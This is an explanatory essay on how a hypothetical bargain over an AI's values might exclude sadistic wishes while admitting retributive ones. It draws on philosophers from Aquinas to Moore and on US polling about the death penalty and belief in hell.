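# Retributive desires and the exclusion of sadism from a bargain over AI values

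## What is a value bargain, and why is retribution a problem for it?

A value bargain is a hypothetical agreement among people, or their idealized representatives, on what an artificial intelligence should aim at. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act reliably on the values of one or more people, and it is one answer to whose values those should be. The designers, or the AI itself, would work out what terms everyone would accept under fair conditions, and the AI would take those terms as its aims.

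Most people would want to keep sadism out of such an agreement. Many people also believe that wrongdoers should suffer because they deserve to, and at first glance this wish resembles the sadist's. Both are wishes for someone else to suffer, even if the suffering serves no further purpose. A designer who wants to exclude sadism but respect retribution needs a rule that can distinguish them.

### Why set an AI's aims by agreement?

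Aligning an AI with even one person is ambiguous. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes following a person's instructions from following their intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values. With many people, there is a further danger that the AI will pursue objectives that reflect the values of only some of them, as Lloyd (2024) describes in *Disagreement, AI alignment, and bargaining*. Lloyd names judicial sentencing among the areas where new AI could do unintended harm, so such a system might make decisions about punishment.

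One way to include everyone is to add up what they want. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if every person and the AI obey the standard axioms of expected utility, and the AI shares any preference that everyone holds, then the AI must maximize a weighted sum of the individual utilities. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues object that somebody has to choose the weights, which requires comparing the strength of different people's preferences on a common scale, and people are unlikely ever to agree on one. They would rather align AI systems with norms that the affected people accept, or hypothetically would. They also doubt that one AI should serve all of humanity, and prefer many systems, each with norms suited to its role.

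Philosophers call this family of views contractualism. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for applying it to AI. Agreement by a fair process avoids domination, in which one party imposes its view on the others. It also benefits everyone, since each person can expect to do better under the contract than with their best alternative outside it.

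An early proposal in the same spirit is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), from Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). An AI built on it would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act where those extrapolated wishes agree, taking into account how strong and settled they are as well as how many people hold them. A strong, settled wish held by 10 percent of humanity might offset a weak and muddled one held by 60 percent. Yudkowsky meant the procedure as a starting point, which humanity's extrapolated wishes could then rewrite or abolish. He included everyone because programmers have no claim to a larger vote than other people, and because he did not want to give anyone a motive to fight over the AI's starting conditions. CEV involves no bargaining, but in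 a later version, parliamentarian CEV (PCEV), idealized delegates for every person negotiate and vote.

### The parts of a bargain

*Fine-Tuning Games* (2023) credits the formal bargaining problem to John Nash, who published it in 1950. Economists represent the preferences of each party to a bargain with numbers called utilities, which are higher for outcomes the party likes better. The disagreement point is the outcome each party gets if they don't reach an agreement. A solution rule picks one of the feasible agreements.

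Suppose Ann and Ben can earn 100 pounds by doing a job together, and each cares only about his or her own money. If they fail to agree, Ann can earn 20 pounds elsewhere and Ben can earn nothing. This outcome is called the disagreement point. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. If Ann's share is x, the product is (x − 20) × (100 − x), which is largest at x = 60. Ann therefore gets 60 pounds and Ben gets 40, so each gains 40 over the disagreement point. If Ann had no other work, they would split the money evenly, so her outside option raises her share by 10 pounds even though she doesn't use it.

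*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) sets out four conditions that only Nash's rule meets. No other feasible agreement may make one party better off without making the other worse off. Parties in identical positions must get identical results. Rescaling one party's utilities must change nothing, so Ann cannot get a larger share by doubling all her numbers. Removing options that the rule would not have chosen must not change the result. Other rules drop at least one of these conditions. Suppose that neither Ann nor Ben has outside work and that Ben has no use for more than 50 pounds. Nash's rule still gives each of them 50. The rival Kalai-Smorodinsky rule keeps the parties' gains in proportion to the most each could gain, here 100 to 50, so Ann gets about 67 pounds and Ben about 33. Because the rules can divide the same money differently, choosing between them is partly a moral decision.

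Levine and colleagues extend Nash's product to any number of people, measuring each person's gain against a baseline without cooperation. They do not expect an AI to compute the ideal contract in every case. It could follow rules that stand in for past bargains, or simulate a negotiation when the stakes justify the effort. They prompted language models to simulate a negotiation in 240 invented cases, such as whether an AI agent may open a protected file whose owner it cannot reach. The models nearly always gave the answer the researchers had labelled correct. Since the researchers supplied the labels, the result is evidence that models can simulate a negotiation, but much weaker evidence that doing so finds fair terms.

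The disagreement point is harder to specify for humanity than for Ann and Ben. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) describes it as the status quo or an outside option, and does not count specifying it as a significant assumption. That is reasonable when the alternative is another job. For a bargain over a very powerful AI, the alternative might be a world without the AI, or a world in which one government builds it to suit itself. A person's "gain" from the same agreement could differ enormously between the two.

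The formula also doesn't depend on what a preference is about. Ann's utility might rise because she gets richer or because Ben gets hurt, and either would count as a gain to Ann in the product. An external preference is one about how other people fare rather than about one's own life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly distinguish "welfare preferences", which concern only a person's own welfare, from "all-things-considered preferences", which also include social and moral considerations. Sadistic and retributive wishes are external, and so is a parent's wish that a child be happy.

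### Filters and output limits

A designer who fears where a bargain might lead can use a filter before bargaining begins to set which preferences count. Or the designer can apply an output limit afterward, which rules out certain outcomes, whatever preferences led to them.

Suppose a man wants prisoners tortured. If a filter removes his wish, the parties bargain as though he did not have it. If an output limit bans torture instead, the wish remains part of his utility, so he can still press for the harshest treatment the ban allows or ask for something in return for leniency. However, a filter does not guarantee any particular outcome, because prisoners may still end up in miserable cells if enough taxpayers want cheap prisons. A designer also needs different information for each device: a description of the forbidden act for an output limit, and an understanding of why people want what they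 want for a filter by motive.

Yudkowsky considered and rejected both devices. He imagined a programmer who extrapolates people's compassion but leaves out their hatred, and replied that the judgment that hatred is bad is itself human, so CEV would already take it into account as part of people's wish to be better. When a correspondent wanted certain rights placed beyond any majority's reach, he answered that writing in a Bill of Rights would amount to "taking over the world", and guessed that if he wrote down ten rights he would get at least three wrong. He thought humanity's extrapolated wishes would probably lead to such a bill anyway. But he admitted that if the bill were not written in and most people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might permit anyone with enough computing power to create innocent minds and torture them. His remaining safeguard was a "Last Judge",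 a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or stop it.

CEV does have one filter. It counts only those desires that the person would want it to count. Yudkowsky's example is Fred, who decides to kill Steve out of hatred but rationalizes the decision by saying that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of what Fred really wants. This example depends on Fred disowning his hatred. It doesn't help with someone who is proud of their hatred, or with someone who has thought the matter through and still believes that murderers ought to suffer.

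### One burglar, four onlookers

Suppose a man breaks into an old woman's house, beats her and steals her savings. A court is about to send him to prison for five years. Four strangers read about the case, and all of them want him imprisoned. Psychologists and economists would call what they support third-party punishment, which means punishment by someone the wrongdoing did not harm.

Dora wants him in prison because she expects the sentence to discourage other burglars. She regards his suffering as a drawback and would choose a fine if it worked equally well.

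Ruth has a retributive preference, meaning that she wants a wrongdoer to suffer because, and to the extent that, the wrong deserves it. Desert is what a person merits for their actions. Her preference is limited by proportionality, the requirement that a punishment be no more severe than the wrong deserves. She thinks five years is about right and would protest if it were fifteen.

Peter's preference is spiteful because he wants the burglar to be worse off regardless of what the burglar deserves. He dislikes the burglar's family and the part of town they come from, and he would be just as glad to see the burglar's innocent brother go to prison.

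Simon has a sadistic preference. He wants the burglar to suffer because the suffering itself pleases him. He has nothing against this man in particular, but he likes to imagine him frightened in his cell.

The four come apart when the facts change.

| Onlooker | If the burglar is innocent | If prison deters nobody | If the judge doubles the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora (deterrence) | Has a reason to jail him only if the public still thinks him guilty | Drops the wish | Agrees only if the extra years prevent more crime |
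| Ruth (retributive) | Drops the wish | Keeps it | Objects |
| Peter (spiteful) | Keeps the wish | Keeps it | Approves |
| Simon (sadistic) | Keeps the wish | Keeps it | Approves |

Peter and Simon give the same answers throughout, but Simon's wish would lapse if he stopped enjoying other people's pain, and Peter's would not.

In this case, the burglar is guilty, the sentence is five years, and all four onlookers ask for the same thing, so an output limit that permits the sentence permits it for all of them. Their differences matter in a bargain because the parties also press for terms beyond this sentence, and a sufficiently powerful AI could make punishment longer and worse than any prison can. Ruth would stop at what the burglar deserves, but Simon has no reason to.

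### The dilemma

A narrow filter might remove only those wishes for suffering that people hold for pleasure or out of ill will, and accept any wish for suffering that they describe as deserved. Simon could then get his wish accepted by describing it the way Ruth describes hers. An AI running CEV might read his mind, which would expose the lie. But Peter may come to sincerely believe that everyone from that part of town deserves to suffer, and the filter would then accept his cruel wish as a wish for justice.

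A broad filter might remove every wish that a person suffer unless the suffering serves some further good. It excludes Simon's and Peter's wishes and allows Dora's, but it also excludes Ruth's, which expresses a moral view that large populations hold. Silencing that view before the bargaining starts comes close to the domination that the bargain was supposed to prevent.

Defenders of the broad filter can reasonably reply that the burglar is a party too, and a contract for mutual benefit has to leave him better off than he would be without it. Suffering that serves no further purpose doesn't benefit him. Ruth can answer that she never claimed her view would benefit anyone. She thinks the burglar ought to suffer whether or not she gains by it, so a formula that counts his suffering as a gain to her misrepresents her view.

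The parties also cannot easily avoid bargaining by using separate AIs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that when an AI's operation does little harm to outsiders, people who disagree can each run their own system and lose only the gains from cooperating. But no AI can grant Ruth's wish about the burglar without affecting him.

A successful rule would have to exclude Simon's and Peter's wishes, even when they sincerely appeal to desert. It should leave Dora's wish untouched. It would have to admit Ruth's wish, but only up to the limit of proportionality, so some person or procedure must settle what a given wrong deserves when people disagree about it. The rule's designers would also have to state it without first deciding for everyone whether retribution is right. Otherwise they would be open to Yudkowsky's complaint about the Bill of Rights, because they would have settled by themselves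 a question they had set up the bargain to answer.

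## How does wanting deserved suffering differ from sadism?

Ruth wants the burglar to serve five years because she thinks he deserves it. Philosophers call this view retributivism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) defines it by three claims. The first is that people who commit certain wrongs, above all serious crimes, deserve to suffer a proportionate punishment. The second is that it is good in itself for a legitimate punisher to give them that punishment, even if nothing else good comes of it. The third is that nobody may intentionally punish the innocent, or punish the guilty more than they deserve.

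Simon's enjoyment of other people's suffering gives him no reason to accept the third claim.

### What retributivists claim

Defenders of retributivism often begin with a case in which punishment has no practical use. A judge must sentence a rapist whom illness has left unable to rape again, and who has enough money to live without crime. The judge could send him to live on a tropical island he has always wanted to visit, if he regularly reports to a prison to pose for videos in prison clothes. The videos would still deter others by persuading the public that he was serving hard time. Many people feel that he should get something worse. The encyclopedia's example draws on Michael Moore, a legal philosopher whom Bauer and Poama, in *Does suffering suffice?* (2020), count among retributivism's most prominent defenders. The case does not perfectly isolate the desire for deserved suffering, because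 someone could object to the state's lie, or to the insult to the victim, without thinking that the man's suffering would be good.

Ruth is a positive retributivist, meaning she thinks desert is a reason to punish. A negative retributivist thinks only that wrongdoers lose their right not to suffer proportionate punishment, so the reason to punish them must come from elsewhere, such as deterrence. The negative retributivist is in effect Dora with a limit added, and she has no retributive preference in the sense used here, since she never wants suffering for its own sake. One argument for the positive form is that the negative form has trouble explaining the limit. If desert gives no reason to punish, it is unclear why the gravity of the wrong should decide how much punishment is too much. On a milder, communicative version of retributivism, wrongdoers deserve condemnation, and prison or fines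 are justified only if they deter, incapacitate, or give the condemnation its meaning.

Immanuel Kant held a very strict version of the positive form. In an excerpt from his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), reprinted in Duindam's *How can punishment be justified?*, Kant imagines a people on an island who agree to dissolve their society and scatter across the world. He says they must first execute the last murderer in their prison, even though his death would no longer protect their society or deter its citizens. If they let him live, "blood guilt" will cling to them as collaborators in a violation of justice. Kant also argues that if a condemned man offers to undergo dangerous medical experiments in return for his life, the court should refuse with contempt, because justice that can be traded away is no longer justice. A strict Kantian would therefore be difficult to include in a value bargain,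 which proceeds by trades.

But Kant also restricts punishment severely. A court may punish a man only because he has committed a crime, and never merely to benefit others. The penalty should match the crime in its effect, though not always literally. A rich nobleman who insults a poorer man should apologize publicly and kiss his hand, because a fine would cost him too little. An execution must not include any mistreatment that would degrade the murderer's humanity. In a passage on forgiveness, Kant writes that no punishment "may be inflicted out of hatred". He would therefore condemn an executioner who shared Simon's pleasures, even while insisting on the execution.

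An obvious objection to retribution is that suffering is bad, so making a wrongdoer suffer seems to add a second bad thing to the crime. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the retributive view a "mysterious piece of moral alchemy" that turns two evils into a good. Retributivists answer that the value of suffering depends on its context. Most people think it fitting for a widow to grieve even though grief hurts, and a wrongdoer's suffering might be fitting in a similar way.

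Retributivists disagree about what exactly is fitting. Suppose the burglar slips on ice before his trial and breaks his back. The accident has given him some of what he deserves if wrongdoers deserve to suffer from whatever cause, but none of it if they deserve punishment. The philosopher Victor Tadros points out that valuing the suffering itself has an odd consequence, which is that someone already in pain might improve the world by committing a crime, because the pain would then be deserved. Retributivists who value suffering may also have to weigh up whole lives, in which case a person could do good deeds in advance to offset a crime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore favors the view that wrongdoers deserve punishment. This view is also further from sadism, since Simon doesn't mind whether the suffering comes from a judge or an accident.

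### Moore's argument from terrible crimes

Moore tries to support Kant's principle with the reactions people have to particular crimes. One of his examples comes from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. An eight-year-old boy accidentally hurts a nobleman's dog. The nobleman locks the boy up overnight and in the morning sets his whole pack of dogs on him in front of the boy's mother. Ivan Karamazov asks his gentle brother Alyosha what should happen to the nobleman, and Alyosha says "Shoot him!" Most readers feel the same, and few of them are thinking about deterrence.

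Moore believes that such feelings are evidence. According to Rosebury (2011), in *Moore's Moral Facts and the Gap in the Retributive Theory*, Moore holds that moral facts cause emotions in decent people, and that these emotions cause true moral beliefs. He also requires that the resulting judgments fit with our other moral judgments and that the emotion be virtuous to feel, since otherwise the fury of a lynch mob would count as evidence too.

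Rosebury shares Alyosha's reaction but doubts that it proves what Moore needs, which is that a person responsible for such a terrible crime deserves to suffer at the hands of the state. Everyone in the debate can agree that the nobleman is responsible. If Alyosha's emotion is a desire that someone shoot the nobleman, it shows only that he has that desire. If it is a belief that the nobleman did wrong, supporters of deterrence already agree. To support Moore, the emotion would have to reveal that the wrong itself makes the shooting right, and Rosebury finds no account of emotion on which it clearly could. Moore might reply that punishing the guilty achieves a good, namely justice. Rosebury answers in *The Intrinsic Good of Justice* that if "justice" just means giving people the suffering they deserve, a just punishment might still be morally wrong.

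Rosebury's criticism weakens the idea that emotions work like eyesight. It is less effective against a modest version of the argument, in which moral theories have to start from firm judgments about cases. Opponents of retributivism also rely on such judgments when they say that causing pain needs a justification. Ruth's preference can differ from Simon's even if Moore is wrong and nobody deserves to suffer, because the difference depends on what each of them wants and why.

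### Nozick on revenge and retribution

Revenge, like retribution, responds to an injury, yet many retributivists reject it. Suppose the old woman's son wants to get even with the burglar. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), the philosopher Robert Nozick drew five contrasts between revenge and retribution, and the son's case can illustrate each.

Retribution responds to a wrong, whereas revenge can respond to any injury or slight. The son might also want revenge on the burglar's lawyer, who embarrassed his mother with hard questions in court but did nothing wrong.

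Retribution has a built-in limit, because the punishment has to fit the seriousness of the wrong. Revenge need not have one. The son may decide to stop at a beating, but taking revenge doesn't require him to stop there.

Revenge is personal. The son acts because the burglar hurt *his* mother, and he may want the burglar to know it. A person can want retribution without any tie to the victim, as Ruth does after only reading about the case.

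Nozick's fourth contrast is that revenge involves pleasure in another person's suffering, while retribution may involve no emotion or a different one, "pleasure at justice being done".

Finally, retribution is general. If Ruth thinks this burglar deserves five years, she has to think others who do the same in similar circumstances deserve a similar sentence, whereas the son can be indifferent to every other burglar.

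The contrast about feeling bears most directly on sadism, but it is also the least secure. *Private Revenge and its Relation to Punishment* accepts most of Nozick's account but calls him "surely wrong" to make pleasure in suffering part of the definition of revenge. The criticism is convincing, because an avenger need not be a sadist. The son might go after the burglar because he thinks his family's honour demands it, and hate every minute.

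Several of the contrasts also concern features that revenge may lack, so they don't rule out an act being both revenge and retribution. The son could want exactly five years for this burglar and for any other, and still take personal satisfaction in it. *Nozick's Revenge* (2009) observes that most retributivists try hard to distance themselves from vengeance, while Nozick gave the analogy between vengeance and retribution real importance.

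### Aquinas on the joy of the saints

If Ruth can take pleasure in justice, an onlooker needs a way to distinguish her pleasure from Simon's. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, faced an extreme form of this problem when he asked how people in heaven regard people in hell. One line from his answer is often quoted on its own. In the standard English translation of *The Summa Theologica* (1947), the saints see the sufferings of the damned "in order that the happiness of the saints may be more delightful to them". Readers often conclude that watching torture is one of the pleasures of heaven.

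The line comes from the first of Aquinas's three articles on the subject, where he argues that the saints appreciate their own happiness more by contrast with the suffering of the damned. In the second, he denies that the saints pity the damned. He reasons that to pity people by choice is to want their misery to end, and the saints cannot want this because it would be contrary to divine justice.

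In the third article, Aquinas considers whether the saints rejoice in the punishment. He distinguishes rejoicing in a thing directly, for what it is, from rejoicing in it indirectly, because of something connected with it. He says that to rejoice in another's evil as such "belongs to hatred", and that the saints do not do this. They rejoice directly in God's justice and their own deliverance, and only indirectly in the punishment. He says people can likewise rejoice in their own hardships, which they do not enjoy, because the hardships help them to deserve eternal life.

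*Seeing the Damned from Heaven* (2022), an essay on the misreading, adds that the translation makes the first article sound crueller than the Latin. *Complaceat*, translated as "more delightful", is closer to "more acceptable" or "more pleasing", and *poena* usually means punishment rather than suffering. The essay also points out that Aquinas stopped writing the *Summa* before he reached this subject. His associate Reginald later compiled the Supplement, which contains these articles, from a commentary Aquinas had written early in his career. The passage is therefore good evidence that Aquinas once drew this distinction, but he might have changed it.

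The full passage clears Aquinas of the usual charge, but it leaves some difficulties. Joy at one's own deliverance is relief, and a person can feel relieved to have escaped a punishment without thinking that anyone deserved it. The absence of pity is harder to accept. Most people who think a murderer should go to prison can still feel sorry for him there, and a retributivist can allow this. Aquinas also thinks that the saints feel only what their reason has already approved, whereas in living people passion often comes first. His distinction is therefore clearest for people who cannot be mistaken about their own motives.

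### Four marks of a retributive preference

These arguments suggest four marks by which a retributive preference differs from a wish for suffering that merely resembles it.

A retributive preference depends on guilt, so Ruth's would not apply if the burglar were innocent. The guilt must also be for something he did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person who hurts others for a trait they cannot help, such as their ethnicity, is confused if he thinks he is punishing them. Peter, who thinks everyone from one part of town deserves to suffer, makes this mistake unless he can name a wrong that each of them committed. A retributive preference can still rest on a factual error. Ruth may sincerely want an innocent man in prison because she has read a misleading report of his trial.

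Ruth's desire to see the burglar punished has an upper limit, because she wants him punished only as much as he deserves. She can object less strongly to a sentence below that limit than to one above it, since punishing him too much wrongs him, while punishing him too little does not clearly wrong anybody. Retributivists admit the limit is hard to locate, and some think desert sets only a rough range within which a judge may consider other things, such as the risk of further crimes. But even a vague limit rules out a life of torture for a burglary.

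Wanting deserved suffering does not depend on who the victim is. Ruth would want the same sentence if the burglar had robbed an old woman she disliked instead of her friend. She can still think it worse to beat someone who is 80 than someone who is 30, because a victim's frailty makes the attack worse whoever she is. But she cannot ask for extra years on the grounds that the victim was her friend.

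The desire for deserved suffering also applies to the person who has it. Moore imagines having committed a terrible crime and says he hopes that he would "feel guilty unto death" and welcome his punishment. Kant says that whatever undeserved evil you do to another, you do to yourself. Real people are weaker than this, and Ruth might well run from the police, but she only has to admit that she would deserve the punishment. Simon enjoys other people's fear, which gives him no comparable reason to accept being afraid himself.

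None of these marks depends on whether someone feels pleasure. Ruth may feel satisfaction when the judge passes sentence and still meet them, while an official who punishes whole families for one man's crime fails them even if he takes no joy in it. The marks describe the preference in its pure form, and actual demands for justice can depart from it. Thomason, in *The Symbol of Justice*, examines other passages in which Kant mentions bloodguilt. In one, the need to avenge a crime seems so strong that the criminal's descendants must suffer if he escapes punishment. Thomason argues that Kant was describing how people think about justice, not recommending that anyone punish the descendants. If she is right, Kant had noticed that the feeling behind retribution can persist even after people stop caring whether the person punished is guilty.

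### Mill and Nietzsche on where the wish comes from

In the fifth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill traces the sense of justice to the desire to hit back at whoever has hurt us or those we care about. Animals have this desire too, he thought, but humans can sympathize more widely and are intelligent enough to see that they share an interest in security with the rest of society. They therefore come to resent harms to strangers, and a just person learns not to resent a private hurt unless society also has an interest in preventing hurts of that kind. Mill saw nothing moral in the desire to retaliate itself, but thought it became moral when people made it serve the common good.

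Mill's account explains some of the marks well. If people have trained their desire to retaliate to serve everyone, it would naturally stop depending on who the victim was. But the account also makes the execution on Kant's island look worse. The islanders' society is about to end, so the execution can do it no good. If Mill is right, the wish for the execution was moral only because of its social purpose, and without that purpose only the original urge to hit back remains.

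In *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), Friedrich Nietzsche traced punishment to the relation between creditor and debtor. When the debtor could not pay, the creditor received the right to make him suffer instead. Nietzsche argued that this suffering could make up for the debt because hurting someone is a pleasure. On this account, people later described the same satisfaction in terms of guilt and desert. Retributivists still say that criminals must "pay their debt to society", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it mysterious how a criminal's suffering could pay anything to his fellow citizens. Nietzsche's account is unpleasant, but it explains the phrase by treating the pleasure of making the criminal suffer as the payment.

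Nietzsche also used Aquinas as evidence, quoting his line about the blessed seeing the punishments of the damned. (The Logic Museum, a website of philosophical texts, cites Nietzsche's discussion beside Aquinas's articles on the saints.) He left out the third article, in which Aquinas denies that the blessed enjoy the punishment as such. The omission is unfair to Aquinas, but Nietzsche could reply that people who enjoy cruelty and are ashamed of it would be keen to draw exactly this distinction.

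Mill's challenge to Ruth concerns the history of her wish, and he can allow that she now sincerely cares about justice. If Nietzsche's account also holds for people today, Ruth is mistaken about her own motives and wants what Simon wants. This is a psychological claim, so evidence about people's motives can support or undermine it.

### Moore's reply

Moore agrees with Nietzsche that retributive feelings often come from *ressentiment*, a festering resentment that Moore says includes cruelty, sadism and envy. He grants that the urge to punish may be bad for us when it comes from such emotions. But he denies that this makes the judgment that someone deserves punishment false. An accountant who goes through the books hoping to ruin a boss he hates may still be right that the boss is stealing.

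This is logically correct, but it protects Moore less than it would protect other retributivists. *Against Retribution* (Clark 2003) reports that Moore himself holds that a morally bad emotion is often, though not always, a sign that the judgment it leads to is false. He needs a rule like this to exclude the lynch mob. The accountant can also prove the theft from the books, but nobody has a comparable way to confirm that a murderer deserves to suffer. If people would feel that he deserves it whether or not he does, their feeling is weak evidence that he does.

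Moore therefore turns to guilt as a better source of the same judgment. Envy and sadism might explain why a man wants others to suffer, but they do not easily explain why he would think he deserved to suffer himself. And if we would accept that we deserved punishment for our own wrongs, Moore thinks it "elitist and condescending" to hold other people to a lower standard.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four objections to this argument. First, a person may do some things to herself that others may not do to her. She may fast in penance, for example, but nobody else may starve her. Second, a philosopher who has never killed anyone may be wrong about how a repentant killer would feel. Third, even if guilt is the right response to one's own crime, it is unclear why prison should be added to it. Fourth, Nietzsche thought that guilt was itself a sickness, in which people turn their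 cruelty on themselves. This last objection is the most fundamental, because it would make guilt another product of cruelty and not independent evidence against his view. But Nietzsche's story about creditors and debtors does not show that ordinary remorse is a form of cruelty, as the objection requires.

Clark also objects that Moore is inconsistent. Moore wants to set aside the sympathy people feel for criminals who had terrible childhoods, partly because it may come from hidden feelings of superiority. Clark replies that it may also come from compassion, which is a virtue. If one virtuous source is enough to defend retribution, it should be enough to defend sympathy too. Moore therefore has, by his own method, a reason for mercy as well as a reason to punish, although this does not refute the retributive judgment.

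Moore therefore shows that a discreditable origin would not refute retributivism, but he does not show that retributivism is true. We can distinguish Ruth from Simon even if it is false. Two wishes can have the same origin and still be wishes for different things, and an innocent prisoner has much more to fear from Simon than from Ruth. Jeffrie Murphy, who spent years defending retributivism, later suspected that a kinder and less angry man would not have found it so attractive. His anger may explain why he took up the theory, but the theory still required letting the innocent go and ending punishment once the guilty had suffered enough.

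## How many people want wrongdoers to suffer, and how much?

A filter that excluded Ruth's view would matter less if few people shared it. Gallup, an American polling company, has asked about the death penalty since 1936, and the answers give a rough first idea of how many people share her view.

### The death penalty

In October 2026, 49 percent of American adults told Gallup that they favored the death penalty for convicted murderers, and 45 percent were opposed. *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level* (Jones, 2026) reports that support had last measured below 50 percent in 1971. Gallup considers the result statistically similar to the 52 percent it found a year earlier, according to Angelus News' *Poll*, a news report on the survey. Support was lowest in 1966, at 42 percent, and highest in 1994, at 80 percent.

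The Pew Research Center found much higher support only three months earlier. Oliphant and Cerda (2026), in *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder*, report that 66 percent of the 3,554 adults Pew surveyed in July were in favor and 32 percent were opposed.

Much of the difference probably comes from how the pollsters reach people. Pew now surveys mostly online, while Gallup built its long trend on telephone interviews. Three times in 2019 and 2020, Pew asked the question both online and by telephone at almost the same time, and support was 9 to 13 points lower by telephone. Opposition was also higher by telephone, so people declining to answer can't explain the whole gap. Some people may be reluctant to give a harsh answer to a live interviewer. Subtracting 9 to 13 points from Pew's latest figure leaves 53 to 57 percent, still above Gallup's 49. News of a failed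 execution in Tennessee may explain some of the remaining difference, since Gallup began its interviews the day after it happened.

Neither figure measures how many people have retributive preferences. Someone might favor executions because she thinks they prevent murders. A retributivist might oppose them because she thinks a murderer deserves life in prison and no more. Many supporters of execution may also want the murderer dead without wanting him to be in pain first.

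### Desert or deterrence?

Dora would stop supporting the death penalty if she learned that executions deter nobody, so it matters what supporters believe about deterrence. In Pew's July survey, 68 percent of adults called the death penalty morally justified for crimes like murder, but only 39 percent said it deterred serious crime. Among supporters, 90 percent called it morally justified and 50 percent said it deterred serious crime, according to Pew Research Center's *Views of administration of capital punishment by age, education, and race* (2026). So about half of supporters, or a third of all American adults, favor the death penalty without saying that it deters. Among supporters who are Democrats or lean Democratic, 86 percent called it morally justified, but only 38 percent said it deters.

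This third could still have other practical reasons. Someone who cares only that an executed murderer cannot kill again, for example, might well call the penalty "morally justified". So pollsters have sometimes asked supporters to explain their reasons in their own words.

When Gallup asked supporters of the death penalty in 2014 why they favored it, the most common answer was "an eye for an eye", which 35 percent gave. Swift, in *Americans*, reports that another 14 percent said "they deserve it" and 14 percent wanted to save taxpayers money. Only 7 percent mentioned what Swift calls deterrence, by which he seems to mean stopping a murderer from killing again. Gallup's *Understanding Americans Support Death Penalty* reports a 2003 survey that counted that reason separately from discouraging other people. In that survey, 37 percent of supporters said something like "an eye for an eye", 13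 percent said "they deserve it", 11 percent cited deterrence and 7 percent wanted to prevent repeat crimes. When Pew Research Center asked in 2011, 53 percent of supporters said that death was the appropriate punishment for murder, and 6 percent cited deterrence.

About half of supporters appealed to desert in each of these surveys, unless many people gave both of Gallup's desert answers. The surveys are old, and the share of supporters who answered "an eye for an eye" had already fallen from half in 1991 by the time of the 2014 survey. But Pew's new figures on deterrence are what one would expect if desert is still a leading reason.

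Pew's categories also don't cleanly separate people's motives. One person whom Pew counted under cost said that "if you took a life you should lose your life", and that the public should not have to pay for murderers to sit around watching television. He resents the expense because he thinks the murderer deserves to die. And someone who says "an eye for an eye" may not be like Ruth. Taken literally, the phrase limits the punishment to one eye for one eye, but Peter could say it about a man he already hated and ignore the limit.

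### Do supporters want the punishment to fit the crime?

Gallup and Pew ask about murder in general. Researchers at Claremont McKenna College's Rose Institute thought this was too crude, because a person might want to execute a terrorist but not someone who shot a shopkeeper. In 2019 they put more detailed questions to about 5,000 registered voters through YouGov. Of those who answered, 38 percent supported the death penalty for most or all murders, 38 percent supported it only for the most aggravated murders, and 24 percent opposed it for most or all murders.

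The researchers then listed fifteen kinds of aggravated murder and asked which should carry the death penalty. Eighty percent chose the rape and murder of a child, but only 49 percent chose killing someone during a robbery. Almost half of those who had just said they opposed the death penalty picked at least one crime, leaving only 13 percent of respondents who rejected it for every murder listed. In a smaller survey in 2020, the researchers added two crimes that do not normally carry the death penalty: killing several people while driving drunk, and a gang member's murder of a rival. Only about a quarter to a third of respondents wanted the death penalty for either.

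These answers fit Ruth's preference well. Most respondents wanted the harshest penalty for some killers and not for others, and they were much more willing to execute a man who tortures and kills on purpose than a drunk driver who kills recklessly. This is roughly what proportionality requires. Dora might also reserve the harshest penalty for the most dangerous people, so the pattern does not prove that respondents were thinking about desert. The answer about gang members is harder to interpret. If respondents thought that a man who joins a gang shares some blame for the violence that kills him, they were judging the wrong itself. If they just cared less about his death, they were basing the punishment on who the victim was, which a retributivist should not do.

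Death is the harshest punishment included in any of these surveys. Someone who would like a murderer tortured for years before his execution gives the same answer as someone who wants him to die painlessly, so the polls cannot show how many people want a harsher punishment than the law allows.

### Believing in hell and wanting it

Many people believe in hell, a more extreme punishment than any court can impose. Pew Research Center's *Religious and spiritual beliefs* (2025) reports that in a large survey from 2023 and 2024, most American adults said they believed in heaven and most said they believed in hell. According to the Indian news site ThePrint, 70 percent believed in at least one of the two. In a 2021 Pew survey, 62 percent of Americans believed in hell and 73 percent in heaven, and 53 percent thought people in hell suffer both psychologically and physically, according to Christianity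 Today's *Heaven and Hell* (2021).

These figures do not show support for eternal torture. A mother who believes in hell may pray every night that her son will not go there, and she might be overjoyed to learn that it does not exist. Another believer may think that hell is just and be glad that God punishes the wicked, yet be horrified at the idea of people building a hell themselves. An AI could not act on either attitude, since neither person is asking anyone on earth to punish anybody.

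Believers also disagree about who deserves hell. Christianity Daily's *62% of Americans Believe Jesus Will Return; 57% Believe Hell Is Real* describes a survey in which 57 percent of Americans said that hell is a literal place of eternal punishment for some people. Only 23 percent accepted the teaching of some churches that even the smallest sin deserves eternal damnation. Many of the others may still think that the worst sinners deserve it, so the gap does not mean that they find hell unjust.

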